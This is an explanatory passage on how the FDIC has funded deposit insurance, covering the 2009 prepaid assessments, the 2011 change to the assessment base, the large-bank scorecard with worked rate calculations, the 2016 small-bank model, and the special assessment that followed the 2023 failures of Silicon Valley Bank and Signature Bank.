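John Dugan, the Comptroller of the Currency and a member of the FDIC's board, voted against the final version. In a statement (OCC 2009), he argued that it was too procyclical because it let the board impose two more charges of the same size that year without asking for further comment. He thought the larger credit line should be used to spread the cost over time, even if the fund went below zero. He also objected to basing the charge on assets. Banks with more than $10 billion of assets would pay 76 percent of the special assessment, compared with nearly 70 percent of regular premiums, although most of the fund's losses came from smaller banks. The average failed bank that had cost the fund money had $2.4 billion of assets.

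The FDIC briefly defended the use of assets, saying that the new base balanced the burden better. Many small banks had argued that assets measured risk more accurately. Congress moved regular premiums to a similar base the following year.

Events supported Dugan's view on public confidence. The FDIC had feared that a balance near zero would make people doubt whether it could protect them. Despite the special assessment, the fund fell below zero the next quarter and stayed there for seven quarters. The FDIC kept paying insured depositors throughout, though the larger credit line probably made it easier for people to believe that it would.

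### Three years of premiums in one day

By September 2009 the more urgent problem was cash. Murton calculated that the two remaining special assessments would together raise only about $11 billion. Banks had lost a combined $3.7 billion in the second quarter, and the special assessment for that quarter was larger than the loss. The FDIC instead required banks to pay their regular premiums early. On December 30 it collected $45.7 billion, covering the last quarter of 2009 and all of 2010 through 2012.

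The Federal Register's *Prepaid Assessments* (2009) explains how the FDIC calculated each bank's prepayment. The agency took the bank's rate on September 30, added 3 basis points for 2011 and 2012, and assumed that its deposits would grow by 5 percent a year. A bank with $1 billion of deposits and a rate of 12 basis points would have paid about $4.9 million, roughly four times its normal annual premium.

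The prepayment replaced $4.9 million of the bank's cash with a prepaid expense, an asset of equal value, so the bank's capital did not change. Each quarter, the bank then charged about $300,000 or more to its earnings, as it would have done anyway, and reduced the prepaid expense by the same amount. The FDIC also let banks give the prepaid expense a risk weight of zero, so they needed no extra capital to hold it. If the FDIC had instead collected the money through a special assessment, the bank would have recorded the full $4.9 million as an expense at once, and its capital would have fallen by that amount before tax.

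In effect, banks made the FDIC an interest-free loan. They could spare the money because they had been building up cash since the credit markets froze in 2008. Even after the prepayment, cash and balances at other institutions averaged 8.0 percent of banks' assets, compared with 5.0 percent from 2003 to 2007. The FDIC could exempt banks that the payment would have endangered. The main trade groups, which had fought the special assessment, supported the prepayment.

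The table compares the immediate effects of the three options.

| Option | FDIC's cash | Fund's balance | Banks' capital | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special assessment | rises | rises | falls | none |
| Prepayment | rises | no change | no change | none |
| Treasury loan | rises | no change | no change | banks pay it through later premiums |

The FDIC owed banks three years of insurance in return for the prepayment, so it recorded the money as a liability and turned it into income one quarter at a time. The fund's balance therefore did not rise when the banks paid.

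A Treasury loan would have let banks keep their cash, but Murton preferred prepayment because the industry would still fund deposit insurance directly and no interest would be due. The FDIC's staff also believed that a loan, unlike a prepayment, would count toward the federal debt limit. These reasons were partly about appearance, since banks would have had to repay a loan too. The prepayment worked because the surviving banks had plenty of cash, even though many were making little profit. If they had also been short of cash, the Treasury would have been the obvious remaining source.

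The FDIC also reduced how much cash it needed. It often sold a failed bank's loans to another bank instead of keeping them, and promised to cover part of any losses. With the prepayment and these loss-sharing agreements, its month-end liquid assets never fell below $34 billion.

### The recovery

The fund's balance became positive in the second quarter of 2011, earlier than the 2012 date Murton had projected. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, had raised the minimum reserve ratio from 1.15 to 1.35 percent and given the FDIC until September 2020 to reach it. The Act also removed the upper limit on the fund and let the FDIC suspend dividends indefinitely. Because the FDIC now had more time, it cancelled the 3-point increase planned for 2011, although banks had already prepaid it. The FDIC applied the surplus from these prepayments to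 later premiums and had to return whatever remained by mid-2013.

The reserve ratio passed 1.15 percent in the second quarter of 2016. Congress had decided that large banks should pay for raising it from there to 1.35 percent, so in July the FDIC began charging banks with at least $10 billion of assets a surcharge of 4.5 basis points a year on the part of their premium base above $10 billion. Before adjustments for affiliated banks, a bank with a base of $50 billion paid an extra $18 million a year, while one with a base of $12 billion paid $900,000. Regular rates fell at the same time. Small banks were also due credits for the part of their regular premiums that helped raise the ratio above 1.15 percent.

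The ratio passed 1.35 percent in 2018, about two years before the deadline, and the surcharge ended. The ratio had taken ten years to rise back above its pre-crisis level. The fund held $102.6 billion at the end of 2018. In 2019 premium income fell by $4.6 billion, according to the FDIC's *Financial Highlights*.

### How much of the shortfall the zero rate explains

In March 2009 the Boston Globe blamed the fund's troubles partly on the decade in which most banks had paid no premiums. *FDIC Collected Few Insurance Fees for a Decade* (Calculated Risk, 2009) quotes the article. Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, told the newspaper that the failure to collect premiums "was surprising to me and of concern" (Angry Bear, *Wasting the Plenty*). She had argued for charging banks as a Treasury official in 2001.

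From 1997 to 2006 banks and thrifts paid less than $700 million in premiums. An average rate of 4 basis points on their year-end deposits would have raised about $19.5 billion over the decade. (The earlier estimate of $14 billion to $15 billion is lower because it left out thrifts and assumed slower deposit growth.) With interest at 5 percent, roughly what the fund's investments were earning, the fund would have had about $24 billion more by the end of 2007.

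The table shows what this would have meant if losses and premiums during the crisis had been unchanged. It ignores interest after 2007. The FDIC had calculated that the 7-basis-point rate would have balanced the fund's income and costs from 1950 to 1994.

| Policy | Fund, end of 2007 (billions) | Reserve ratio, end of 2007 | Fund, end of 2009 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $52.4 | 1.22% | −$20.9 |
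| No credits for past premiums | $55.5 | 1.29% | −$16.2 |
| 4 basis points, with everything above 1.50 percent returned | $64.4 | 1.50% | −$8.9 |
| 4 basis points, with no dividends | $76.6 | 1.78% | $3.3 |
| 7 basis points, with no dividends | $95.4 | 2.22% | $22.1 |

A modest premium would therefore have kept the fund just above zero at the end of 2009 if the FDIC could have kept all the money. But the 2006 act's dividend rule would have returned about half of the extra $24 billion to banks before the crisis. The FDIC could have prevented this by suspending dividends, but that would have been hard to justify when almost no banks were failing.

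Staying above zero is also a low standard. To meet even the old minimum of 1.15 percent at the end of 2009, the fund would have needed $62 billion, $83 billion more than it had. The missing premiums account for less than a third of that gap. Even with them, the FDIC would have had to raise premiums during the recession, and it would probably have had to collect some early, though a smaller amount.

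The rest of the gap came from the size of the losses. The FDIC charged the fund $99.5 billion for them in two years, equal to 2.3 percent of the deposits it had insured at the end of 2007. Some of this was for failures that had not yet happened, and the agency later revised some of its estimates down. But a fund held near 1.25 percent of insured deposits could not have absorbed these losses without large new premiums, even if banks had paid into it steadily. The zero rate was mostly a consequence of that target. When the crisis began, the fund was only about $1.2 billion short of the target. The FDIC has since adopted a target of 2 percent.

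These calculations also assume that the same banks would have failed whatever premiums they had paid. If risk-based premiums would have made some of them more careful, the zero rate did damage beyond the missing revenue.

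## The 2011 premium base and large-bank scorecards

The Dodd-Frank Act also changed the premium base from domestic deposits to total assets minus tangible equity, which the FDIC measures as core capital. The new base is roughly everything a bank owes, including foreign deposits and money borrowed from other financial firms.

Suppose two banks each have $20 billion of assets and $2 billion of core capital, so each owes $18 billion. One owes all of it to domestic depositors. The other has $6 billion of domestic deposits and $12 billion of wholesale borrowing, which is money from other banks and large investors. The FDIC lowered its rates to collect about the same total from the larger base. A rate of 2 basis points on the new base raised roughly as much as 3 on the old, so the table uses 15 basis points before the change and 10 after.

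| Bank | Old base | Old premium | New base | New premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded by deposits | $18 billion | $27 million | $18 billion | $18 million |
| Funded mostly by borrowing | $6 billion | $9 million | $18 billion | $18 million |

The 2009 surcharge on secured debt had already narrowed this gap. At its maximum, it would have raised the second bank's old premium by half, to $13.5 million. The new base made the surcharge unnecessary, and the FDIC dropped it.

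Wholesale lenders can add to the FDIC's losses even though it does not insure them. Secured lenders take their collateral before the FDIC recovers anything. Short-term unsecured lenders tend to withdraw their money before a bank fails, and the bank replaces that money with insured deposits or secured loans. The FDIC's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing* (2011) therefore defends the new base as a better measure of what the fund stands to lose. In the Senate, Kay Bailey Hutchison, who co-sponsored the change, argued that bad mortgages and the securities built on them, not deposits, had caused the crisis. Her argument supports charging risky banks a higher rate, but it does not by itself justify a larger base.

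The change moved costs from small banks to large ones. According to Garnett and colleagues, banks with more than $10 billion of assets held 80 percent of the industry's assets but paid only 70 percent of premiums before the change, and about 80 percent after it. Murton and Jarvill (2011) calculated in *Final Rule on the Deposit Insurance Assessment Base, Assessment Rate Adjustments, Dividends* that large banks as a group would pay 12 percent more and small banks 30 percent less. Only 84 of 7,661 small banks would pay more. Of the 110 large banks, 51 would pay more and 59 less, because the FDIC was also changing how it set their rates.

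Some commenters objected, much as Dugan had in 2009, that large banks had caused little of the fund's recent losses. The FDIC replied that Congress had intended large banks to pay more. The fund's losses also understated the risk from these banks, since the government had rescued some that might otherwise have failed.

Others wanted to cap premiums for banks with few deposits. The FDIC refused, partly because a bank could then have lowered its premiums by moving assets to an affiliate that had reached the cap. It did allow deductions for custodial banks, which hold securities for clients, and for banks that mainly serve other banks. Large banks later replaced some wholesale borrowing with domestic deposits.

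### Replacing credit ratings

From 2007, the FDIC set rates for the safest large banks partly by the credit ratings on their long-term debt, which counted as much as examiners' ratings. Both kinds of rating were often slow to change when a large bank's condition got worse, so in 2009 the FDIC added financial ratios. In April 2010 it proposed dropping credit ratings, and that July the Dodd-Frank Act required all federal agencies to stop relying on them. The FDIC probably lost little by this, because adding the ratings did not improve its predictions for the large banks with enough past ratings to test.

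The FDIC also wanted to charge banks when they took risks rather than after their loans had gone bad, so it looked for measures that could identify risky banks about three years ahead. For example, it wanted measures whose 2006 values would have indicated which banks would be in trouble at the end of 2009.

A scorecard for banks with at least $10 billion of assets took effect in April 2011. A second version covers "highly complex" banks, mainly those with at least $50 billion of assets that belong to groups with at least $500 billion. It adds measures of trading risk, short-term funding and exposure to individual trading partners. The scoring formulas were still in the regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces their text.

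### Scoring one bank

The standard scorecard begins with a performance score from 0 (safest) to 100 (riskiest). The score is based 30 percent on examiners' ratings, 50 percent on measures of the bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets, and 20 percent on measures of its ability to withstand a loss of funding. The table applies the scorecard to a hypothetical bank from the FDIC's rule.

| Measure | Weight | Safest value | Riskiest value | This bank | Score | Points |
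|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted CAMELS rating | 30% | 1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 50.60 | 15.18 |
| Core capital / assets | 5% | 13% | 6% | 6.98% | 86.00 | 4.30 |
| Concentration (higher-risk assets / capital and reserves) | 17.5% | 0% | 135% | 162% | 100.00 | 17.50 |
| Core earnings / assets | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0.67% | 66.50 | 6.65 |
| Credit quality (criticized assets / capital and reserves) | 17.5% | 7% | 100% | 114% | 100.00 | 17.50 |
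| Core deposits / liabilities | 12% | 87% | 5% | 60.25% | 32.62 | 3.91 |
| Liquid assets / possible withdrawals | 8% | 243% | 7% | 69.58% | 73.48 | 5.88 |
| Performance score | | | | | | 70.92 |

For most measures, the score rises in a straight line from 0 at the safest value to 100 at the riskiest. The capital measure runs from 13 percent of assets, which scores 0, to 6 percent, which scores 100. This bank's capital is 6.98 percent of its assets, 6.02 points of the way along that 7-point range, so it scores 86. Most of the end points are the 10th and 90th percentiles among large banks between 2000 and 2009.

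The CAMELS score follows a curve instead. The FDIC averages the six component ratings, giving capital and management the most weight, and converts the average, C, into a score:

score = 25 + (20 ÷ 3) × (C² − 1)

The concentration and credit quality measures each use the worse of two scores. One concentration score is based on higher-risk assets, which are construction loans, loans to heavily indebted companies, subprime consumer loans and mortgages that let borrowers postpone payments. The other covers seven types of loan. It weights each type by its past losses, squares the result and increases it if the bank has been expanding that type quickly. Construction loans have six times the weight of first mortgages, so after squaring they count 36 times as much. For credit quality, one score is based on assets that the bank or its regulator has criticized, which suits business lending. The other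 is based on assets that are already performing badly, which suits consumer lending.

Capital has a direct weight of only 5 percent, but raising it can also improve a bank's concentration and credit quality scores, because both compare risky assets with capital and reserves.

The FDIC next estimates how much the fund would lose if the bank failed. It assumes that by then uninsured domestic deposits would have fallen by 58 percent and foreign deposits by 80 percent, while insured deposits would have grown by 10 percent. It shrinks the bank's assets to match and reduces its capital to 2 percent of assets. It applies standard loss rates to the remaining assets, such as zero for Treasury securities, 19.4 percent for first mortgages and 38.2 percent for construction loans. Secured lenders are paid first, and the FDIC treats foreign deposits the same way because foreign governments might seize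 assets to protect those deposits.

For this bank, the estimated loss is 23.62 percent of domestic deposits. On a scale where 28 percent scores 100, that gives a loss severity score of 84.36. The FDIC converts the score into a multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2:

multiplier = 0.8 + 0.005 × (84.36 − 5) = 1.197

Multiplying the performance score of 70.92 by 1.197 gives a total score of 84.9. (The FDIC's own example switches to different figures at this point, so its total is lower.) A total score of 30 or less earns the minimum rate, and one of 90 or more the maximum. Between those points the rate follows a curve that gets steeper as the score rises:

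rate = minimum + (1.4245 × (score ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385) × (maximum − minimum)

Under the 2011 limits of 5 and 35 basis points, this bank's rate is about 30 basis points. If its premium base is $20 billion, it pays $60 million a year, compared with $10 million at the minimum rate. (The limits fell to 3 and 30 basis points in 2016.)

The scorecard was the first system to use an explicit estimate of the likely loss in setting a bank's rate. The agency limited the estimate's effect on the total score to 20 percent in either direction because the measure was new and left out some important risks, such as obligations not on a bank's balance sheet. The estimate can still change a high-scoring bank's rate by more than 20 percent because the curve is steep. If this bank's estimated loss were half as large, its rate would fall from 30 basis points to about 18.

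### The price of extra risk

Under the scorecard, a bank can pay more for risky lending before any loan goes bad. For example, suppose a relatively safe bank has a total score of 45, a premium base of $20 billion, and $2 billion of capital and reserves. If it replaces $2.16 billion of safe assets with construction loans, its higher-risk assets rise from 27 to 135 percent of capital and reserves. If nothing else in its score changes, its total score rises to 59 and its rate from 7.7 to 12.6 basis points. The bank then pays almost $10 million more a year, or about 0.45 percent of the new loans.

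Above 135 percent, more of these loans would not raise the concentration score. The riskier bank in the table is past that point, and its score for criticized assets is also at the maximum. Extreme values like these are one reason the FDIC kept the power to raise or lower a bank's total score by up to 15 points.

Using that power to lower the riskier bank's score by 15 points would cut its rate from 30 to about 18 basis points, while using it to raise the score would take the rate to the maximum of 35 basis points. Several commenters called the power too large or too subjective, and two wanted the FDIC to use it only to lower scores. The FDIC answered that the formula could not measure things like lending standards or the quality of collateral, an omission banks themselves had complained about. The FDIC has to warn a bank before raising its score and consider the bank's response. It had used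 a smaller version of this power in the third quarter of 2008, when it adjusted the rates of 16 large banks and raised 14 of them.

Some commenters said premiums would still rise in recessions. The FDIC conceded that some of its measures worsen in bad times but thought the new system was less procyclical than the old one. Examiners' ratings, earnings and credit quality make up 57.5 percent of the performance score, and all three usually worsen in a downturn. The scorecard therefore shifts only part of the charge to when a bank takes the risk.

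Banks also argued over definitions. The FDIC agreed to leave business loans of $1 million or less out of the higher-risk category, but it kept interest-only mortgages in. It refused to average the paired measures and kept using the worse of the two, because an average could hide a problem. It removed consumer credit scores from its definition of a subprime loan because the companies that produce the scores could change their models at any time.

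### Adjustments for debt and brokered deposits

After calculating a bank's initial rate, the FDIC adjusts it for some kinds of funding. Long-term unsecured debt lowers the rate because its holders lose their money before the fund does:

reduction = (long-term unsecured debt ÷ premium base) × (40 basis points + initial rate)

If the riskier bank had $1 billion of this debt, or 5 percent of its base, its rate would fall by 5 percent of 70 basis points, which is 3.5 basis points, saving it $7 million a year. About $3 million of this offsets the premium it pays because the new base includes the debt, and the other $4 million rewards it for protecting the fund.

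The reduction cannot exceed 5 basis points or half the initial rate, whichever is less. Some commenters thought this unfair to safe banks, whose low rates gave them a lower cap. The FDIC replied that a rate at or near zero would create moral hazard and that every bank should pay something.

Debt protects the fund less if another insured bank holds it, because the issuer's failure can then weaken the holder. The FDIC therefore charges a bank holding such debt 50 basis points on any amount above 3 percent of its core capital. This charge roughly cancels the discount that the issuing bank receives. Few other parts of the system charge a bank for its connections to other banks.

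Brokered deposits, which a bank obtains through intermediaries, can raise a bank's rate:

increase = ((brokered deposits − 10% of domestic deposits) ÷ premium base) × 25 basis points

A large bank with a base of $20 billion, $15 billion of domestic deposits and $3 billion of brokered deposits would pay about 1.9 basis points more, or $3.75 million a year. The increase cannot exceed 10 basis points, and well capitalized banks with a rating of 1 or 2 are exempt. The FDIC argued that several costly failures had involved rapid growth funded by brokered deposits, and that buyers pay less for a failed bank that relies on them. Many commenters said some kinds of brokered deposits were stable, but they did not persuade the agency.

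### Fitting the scorecard to staff judgement

Too few large banks had failed for the FDIC to build a reliable model from past failures and use it to choose the measures and weights. The FDIC also thought that using data from small banks would misprice the risks of large ones.

FDIC analysts ranked the large banks by how risky they judged them to be at the end of 2009, with those that had failed or received significant government support at the worst end. The FDIC then tested how well measures from 2005 to 2008 predicted this ranking, using regression to estimate how much each one contributed. The results largely determined each measure's weight. For example, the weighted CAMELS rating accounted for about 32 percent of the combined effect of all the measures, and the FDIC gave it a weight of 30 percent.

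With 2006 data, the scorecard's measures explained 46 percent of the variation in the ranking, compared with 21 percent for the financial ratios and examiners' ratings in the existing method. This comparison left out the credit ratings that the existing method also used, because many banks lacked a long enough ratings history.

The better fit is weaker evidence than it looks. By the end of 2009, the analysts knew which banks had got into trouble and what kinds of lending had hurt them. Anyone who had just watched construction lenders fail would probably rank the remaining ones as risky, and a formula that penalizes construction loans would match that ranking. The analysts probably also used some of the same information as the scorecard, such as examiners' findings. The FDIC also chose its measures partly for how well they predicted this ranking, so the fit was not an independent test. One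 commenter objected that the FDIC had not shown that its staff's ranking reflected the true risk to the fund.

The FDIC checked the scorecard against what happened to the banks. The 12 percent of large banks with the worst total scores at the end of 2006 accounted for more than 60 percent of failures over the next three years. This is better evidence than the ranking, but the FDIC counted rescued banks and near-failures as failures, and the data came from the same crisis.

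Examiners' ratings, capital, concentration and core deposits predicted failure in every year the FDIC tested. Earnings, credit quality and liquidity were not statistically significant in several of those years, yet together they make up 35.5 percent of the performance score.

Another commenter suggested asking reinsurers to bid for some of the risk, which would have given the FDIC an outside opinion on its prices. The agency said it had explored this but found no practical way to do it for large banks. Outsiders could not fully check the scores because examiners' ratings and the data for several other measures were confidential. The FDIC acknowledged that any statistical analysis relies on past data and might miss new risks. The scorecard could not be properly tested until large banks failed under it, which first happened in 2023.

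### The small-bank model of 2016

The FDIC had much better data for small banks, because hundreds of them failed during and after the crisis. Its old method estimated the chance that examiners would downgrade a healthy bank within a year, because there had been too few recent failures to study. In 2016 the FDIC replaced that method with a model that estimates the chance of failure within three years.

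The new model uses capital, earnings, bad loans, foreclosed property, brokered deposits, examiners' ratings and asset growth above 10 percent a year. It also includes an index that gives more weight to types of loan with high past losses. The FDIC abolished the four risk categories for established small banks but kept limits based on examiners' overall ratings. Whatever the model's result, a bank rated 1 or 2 pays an initial rate of 3 to 16 basis points, a bank rated 3 pays 6 to 30, and a bank rated 4 or 5 pays 16 to 30.

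To compare the two methods, the FDIC calculated how well each would have ranked banks by their risk of failing over the next three years. It used the accuracy ratio, which is 1 if every bank that failed ranked as riskier than every bank that survived, and 0 if the ranking was no better than chance.

| Data from | New method | Old method |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 2007 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
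| 2008 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The new method's advantage was largest in 2006, before most of the losses appeared, when a higher premium could have done the most good. By 2011 the weak banks were easy to identify, and the two methods did almost equally well.

These figures are better than those for large banks in one respect, because they measure actual failures instead of staff opinion. But the test used past data, and the FDIC built the new model with failures through 2014, including the ones it was supposed to predict from 2006. The old method was based mainly on data from 1984 to 2005, so its test on the crisis was much closer to a real forecast. The old method was also designed to predict downgrades, which probably lowered its score. Even so, its 0.35 may be a better guide than the new model's 0.70 to how well a pricing formula will work in a crisis its designers have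 not seen.

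## The 2023 bank failures and the special assessment

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed within two months in 2023. Among ordinary American banks and thrifts, only Washington Mutual's failure in 2008 had been larger. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion of assets, had invested heavily in long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. Rising interest rates caused at least $4.52 billion of losses on these investments, according to *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026).

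A safe bond can lose a lot of value when interest rates rise. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5 percent a year and new bonds start to pay 4 percent, a buyer will offer only about $80 for each $100 of the old one. A bank that plans to keep the bond until it matures does not have to deduct the $20 loss from its capital. But if depositors want their money back before then, the bank may have to sell the bond and deduct the loss.

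About 88 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to technology startups. On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, about a quarter of the total, and tried to withdraw roughly $100 billion more on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. Two days later, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, where 67 percent of deposits were uninsured. First Republic, which held many mortgages with low fixed rates, failed on May 1.

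### Protecting uninsured depositors

The FDIC must normally handle a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least. A company with $10 million at Silicon Valley Bank would have received $250,000 at once and a claim on the bank's remaining assets for the other $9.75 million. The law allows more generous treatment under a systemic risk exception. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary decides whether to invoke it after consulting the President. The Secretary invoked it for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature on March 12, and the FDIC protected every depositor in full.

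The FDIC says in the Federal Register (2023) that depositors had begun withdrawing money from other banks with large uninsured deposits, and that these withdrawals slowed markedly after the announcement. The exception probably helped, but on the same day the Federal Reserve began offering banks loans against the face value of their bonds, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Banks had already been paying premiums on uninsured deposits, which are part of the premium base, but those premiums did not entitle depositors to coverage above the insurance limit.

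By November 2023 the FDIC expected the two failures to cost $18.7 billion. It split each bank's loss according to the share of deposits that had been uninsured.

| Bank | Estimated loss | Uninsured share | Loss from protecting uninsured depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | $17.8 billion | 88% | $15.7 billion |
| Signature | $0.9 billion | 67% | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $18.7 billion | | $16.3 billion |

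The law required the FDIC to recover the $16.3 billion through a special assessment. The deposit insurance fund covered the other $2.4 billion, as well as the cost of First Republic, which the FDIC first put at about $13 billion. JPMorgan Chase took over all of First Republic's deposits, so the uninsured depositors there lost nothing either, but the FDIC did not need the exception to arrange the sale. All insured banks contribute to the fund, so small banks helped to pay for First Republic through their regular premiums, even though most of them paid nothing towards the special assessment.

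### What the premium formula missed

Premium rates and scores are confidential, but the FDIC's reviews revealed a good deal about Signature. Examiners gave the bank the same overall CAMELS rating from 2017 until March 11, 2023, and called its condition satisfactory, according to FindKnowDo's *FDIC Finds Poor Management and Lack of Oversight*. "Satisfactory" corresponds to a rating of 2. The FDIC had struggled to staff the team that examined Signature, though FindKnowDo doubts that this fully explains the unchanged rating.

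The FDIC (2023) blamed Signature Bank's failure on poor management and "rapid, unrestrained growth." It also acknowledged that it should have lowered the bank's rating much sooner, the RV Times reported. An accounting firm hired by the FDIC's inspector general reached similar conclusions in *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (FDIC OIG, 2023). According to NASCUS's *Review of FDIC’s Handling of Failure of Signature Bank Finds Inconsistency* (2023), the firm found that Signature had too little liquidity and weak plans for raising cash in an emergency, and that the FDIC had missed chances to downgrade the bank's management rating.

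Silicon Valley Bank's former chief financial officer testified that the bank too had consistently received satisfactory ratings, according to Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*. However, he was testifying in his own defence, and the judge later found him negligent.

The parts of the large-bank scorecard that didn't depend on examiners' ratings were also poorly suited to this kind of failure. They didn't measure how much value a bank's bonds would lose if interest rates rose. The scorecard's list of higher-risk assets covered loans that borrowers might not repay, so it left out US government bonds, which were going to be repaid. First Republic may have scored worse because its many interest-only mortgages were considered more likely to default, but the bank's main problem was that they paid too little interest.

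The scorecard also treated most uninsured deposits as stable funding. Its definition of core deposits excluded brokered deposits and uninsured time deposits, such as large certificates of deposit, but included uninsured money in checking accounts. A startup's $10 million payroll account therefore improved a bank's score as much as the same amount spread across thousands of households' insured accounts. The liquidity measure distinguished uninsured deposits from insured ones, but it assumed withdrawals of only 10 percent of the uninsured deposits and 5 percent of the insured ones.

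A hypothetical bank shows how much these gaps could matter. It is rated 2 on every CAMELS component, its core capital is 8 percent of assets, and core deposits make up 90 percent of its liabilities. It has few risky or troubled loans, ordinary earnings and a middling liquidity score. The table assumes the scorecard's adjustment for the likely size of the loss leaves the score unchanged, and uses the 2022 limits of 3 and 30 basis points. Each middle row changes one thing.

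| Case | Total score | Rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard as written | 32.3 | 3.3 |
| Liquidity gets the worst possible score | 36.3 | 3.8 |
| Bond losses count, and halve the bank's capital | 40.3 | 4.5 |
| Examiners lower every component to 3 | 42.3 | 4.9 |
| 88 percent of deposits no longer count as core | 43.5 | 5.1 |
| All four changes | 65.5 | 12.8 |

Under the formula as written, this bank pays almost the minimum rate. Correcting any one of the four measures adds less than 2 basis points because the pricing curve is nearly flat at low scores, but correcting all four nearly quadruples the rate.

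Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost about 8.5 percent of its assets, according to the November 2023 estimate. For a bank with losses of that size, a premium of 3.3 basis points would be fair if its annual chance of failing were about 0.4 percent, and 12.8 basis points would be fair if the chance were about 1.5 percent. Either probability might have looked reasonable in 2021, when interest rates were low. By late 2022 the bank's risk was much higher, and even the corrected rate was probably too low.

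Signature's growth revealed another gap in the pricing system. Small banks pay higher premiums when their total assets grow rapidly, but Signature, with more than $100 billion of assets, was far too large for the small-bank model. The large-bank scorecard covers growth mainly in particular types of lending.

### Who paid the special assessment

The FDIC based the special assessment on each banking organization's uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, after subtracting $5 billion. Banks under the same holding company shared one deduction. The rate was 3.36 basis points a quarter, or about 13.4 a year, for eight quarters starting with the first quarter of 2024.

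The FDIC expected 114 organizations, less than 3 percent of the total, to pay. The 48 with more than $50 billion in assets would pay 95.3 percent of the special assessment. No organization with less than $5 billion in assets would pay anything.

The FDIC gives the example of a bank with $7.5 billion of uninsured deposits. After the $5 billion deduction, its base is $2.5 billion, so it owes $840,000 a quarter. The table adds a smaller and a larger bank, and uses the lower rate of 2.97 basis points that the FDIC later set for the eighth quarter.

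| Uninsured deposits | Base | Quarters 1–7 (each) | Quarter 8 | Total | Total as a share of uninsured deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | none | none | none | none | none |
| $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $840,000 | $742,500 | $6.6 million | 8.8 basis points |
| $100 billion | $95 billion | $31.9 million | $28.2 million | $251.7 million | 25.2 basis points |

The FDIC considered exempting banks below a certain size instead of using a deduction. But then a bank just above the cutoff would have owed a large sum while a slightly smaller one owed nothing. With the deduction, the charge rises gradually from zero.

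Banks had to record the whole special assessment as an expense as soon as it was probable and they could estimate it, even though they paid it over two years. The FDIC calculated that the expense would equal an average of 20.4 percent of one quarter's pre-tax income for the organizations that paid, and more than 30 percent for 15 of them. It also calculated that the assessment would reduce their core capital by an average of 0.62 percent and leave none of them below the required minimum.

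Two commenters wanted banks to treat the special assessment as a prepaid expense, as in 2009. The FDIC refused because banks would have had to pay the full amount in cash upfront. This time the industry was earning about $290 billion a year, and the main worry was that depositors might withdraw their money.

### How the bill changed

The final cost depends on what the FDIC recovers from the failed banks' assets and what it owes their creditors, so the agency has revised its estimate several times.

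| Date | Loss to recover | Collection plan |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $15.8 billion | 12.5 basis points a year for two years |
| November 2023 | $16.3 billion | 3.36 basis points a quarter for eight quarters |
| March 2024 | $19.2 billion | the same, plus two more quarters at a lower rate |
| September 2025 | $16.7 billion | 3.36 basis points for seven quarters and 2.97 for the eighth |

Kaufman argued for charging banks after a loss partly because the FDIC would then know its size. But the FDIC was still revising its estimate by billions of dollars a year or more after the 2023 failures. Even so, the highest estimate in the table is only about a fifth above the lowest, which is far more precise than any forecast of the cost before the banks failed.

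After the FDIC proposed the charge, some banks also amended the amount of uninsured deposits they had reported for the end of 2022. Some had wrongly left out deposits that they had backed with collateral or that came from their own affiliates. Every $10 billion that a bank removed from its base would have saved it about $27 million.

The rate in the May proposal implied an assessment base of about $6.3 trillion. By November, amendments to banks' reports had reduced it to $6.0 trillion. The FDIC reminded banks of the reporting rules and began checking their figures, and later amendments raised the base again. The amounts the FDIC collected in 2024 and 2025 imply a base of about $6.3 trillion. Some of the early amendments may have been honest corrections, but banks clearly had a new reason to look for errors.

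In December 2025 the FDIC cut the last payment of the special assessment because the full rate would have collected about $250 million too much, according to its *Special Assessment Collection* (2025). The agency also promised to reduce banks' later premiums if they overpaid, and it will charge them once more if they have paid too little when it finishes winding up the two failed banks.

The largest known uncertainty was a lawsuit by Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company to recover $1.71 billion it had kept at the bank. The FDIC included that amount in the loss but refused to pay, arguing that the parent owed it money for mismanaging the bank. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled for the FDIC after a 12-day trial. The following month, an appeals court rejected another of the company's arguments, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*.

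If the FDIC's victory becomes final and the other estimates do not change, banks will have overpaid by about 10 percent. The bank with $7.5 billion of uninsured deposits would get back roughly $680,000. In January 2026, the American Bankers Association asked the FDIC to skip the eighth payment and settle the difference after the lawsuit, according to FindKnowDo's *ABA Asks FDIC to Reduce "Special Assessments" for the Deposit Insurance Fund*. That payment was expected to raise about $1.9 billion, nearly all of which may have been unnecessary.

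### Benefit or risk?

The law required the FDIC to consider which kinds of institutions had benefited from the rescue. The agency argued that large banks and those with many uninsured deposits had benefited most, because they would have suffered most if the runs had spread. At organizations with more than $250 billion of assets, an average of 50.4 percent of domestic deposits were uninsured, compared with 33.0 percent at those with $1 billion to $5 billion.

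One commenter replied that the biggest banks had not benefited at all and had been a source of strength. Some evidence supports this. In the first quarter of 2023, uninsured deposits fell by about 8 percent across the industry but by only 2.1 percent at the eight largest and most interconnected US banks. Two of the eight gained uninsured deposits, though some of the others lost a good deal, one of them nearly 17 percent. The heaviest and most widespread losses were at banks with $50 billion to $250 billion of assets. Charging banks by the dollar amount of their uninsured deposits made the very largest ones pay more than their exposure to a run justified.

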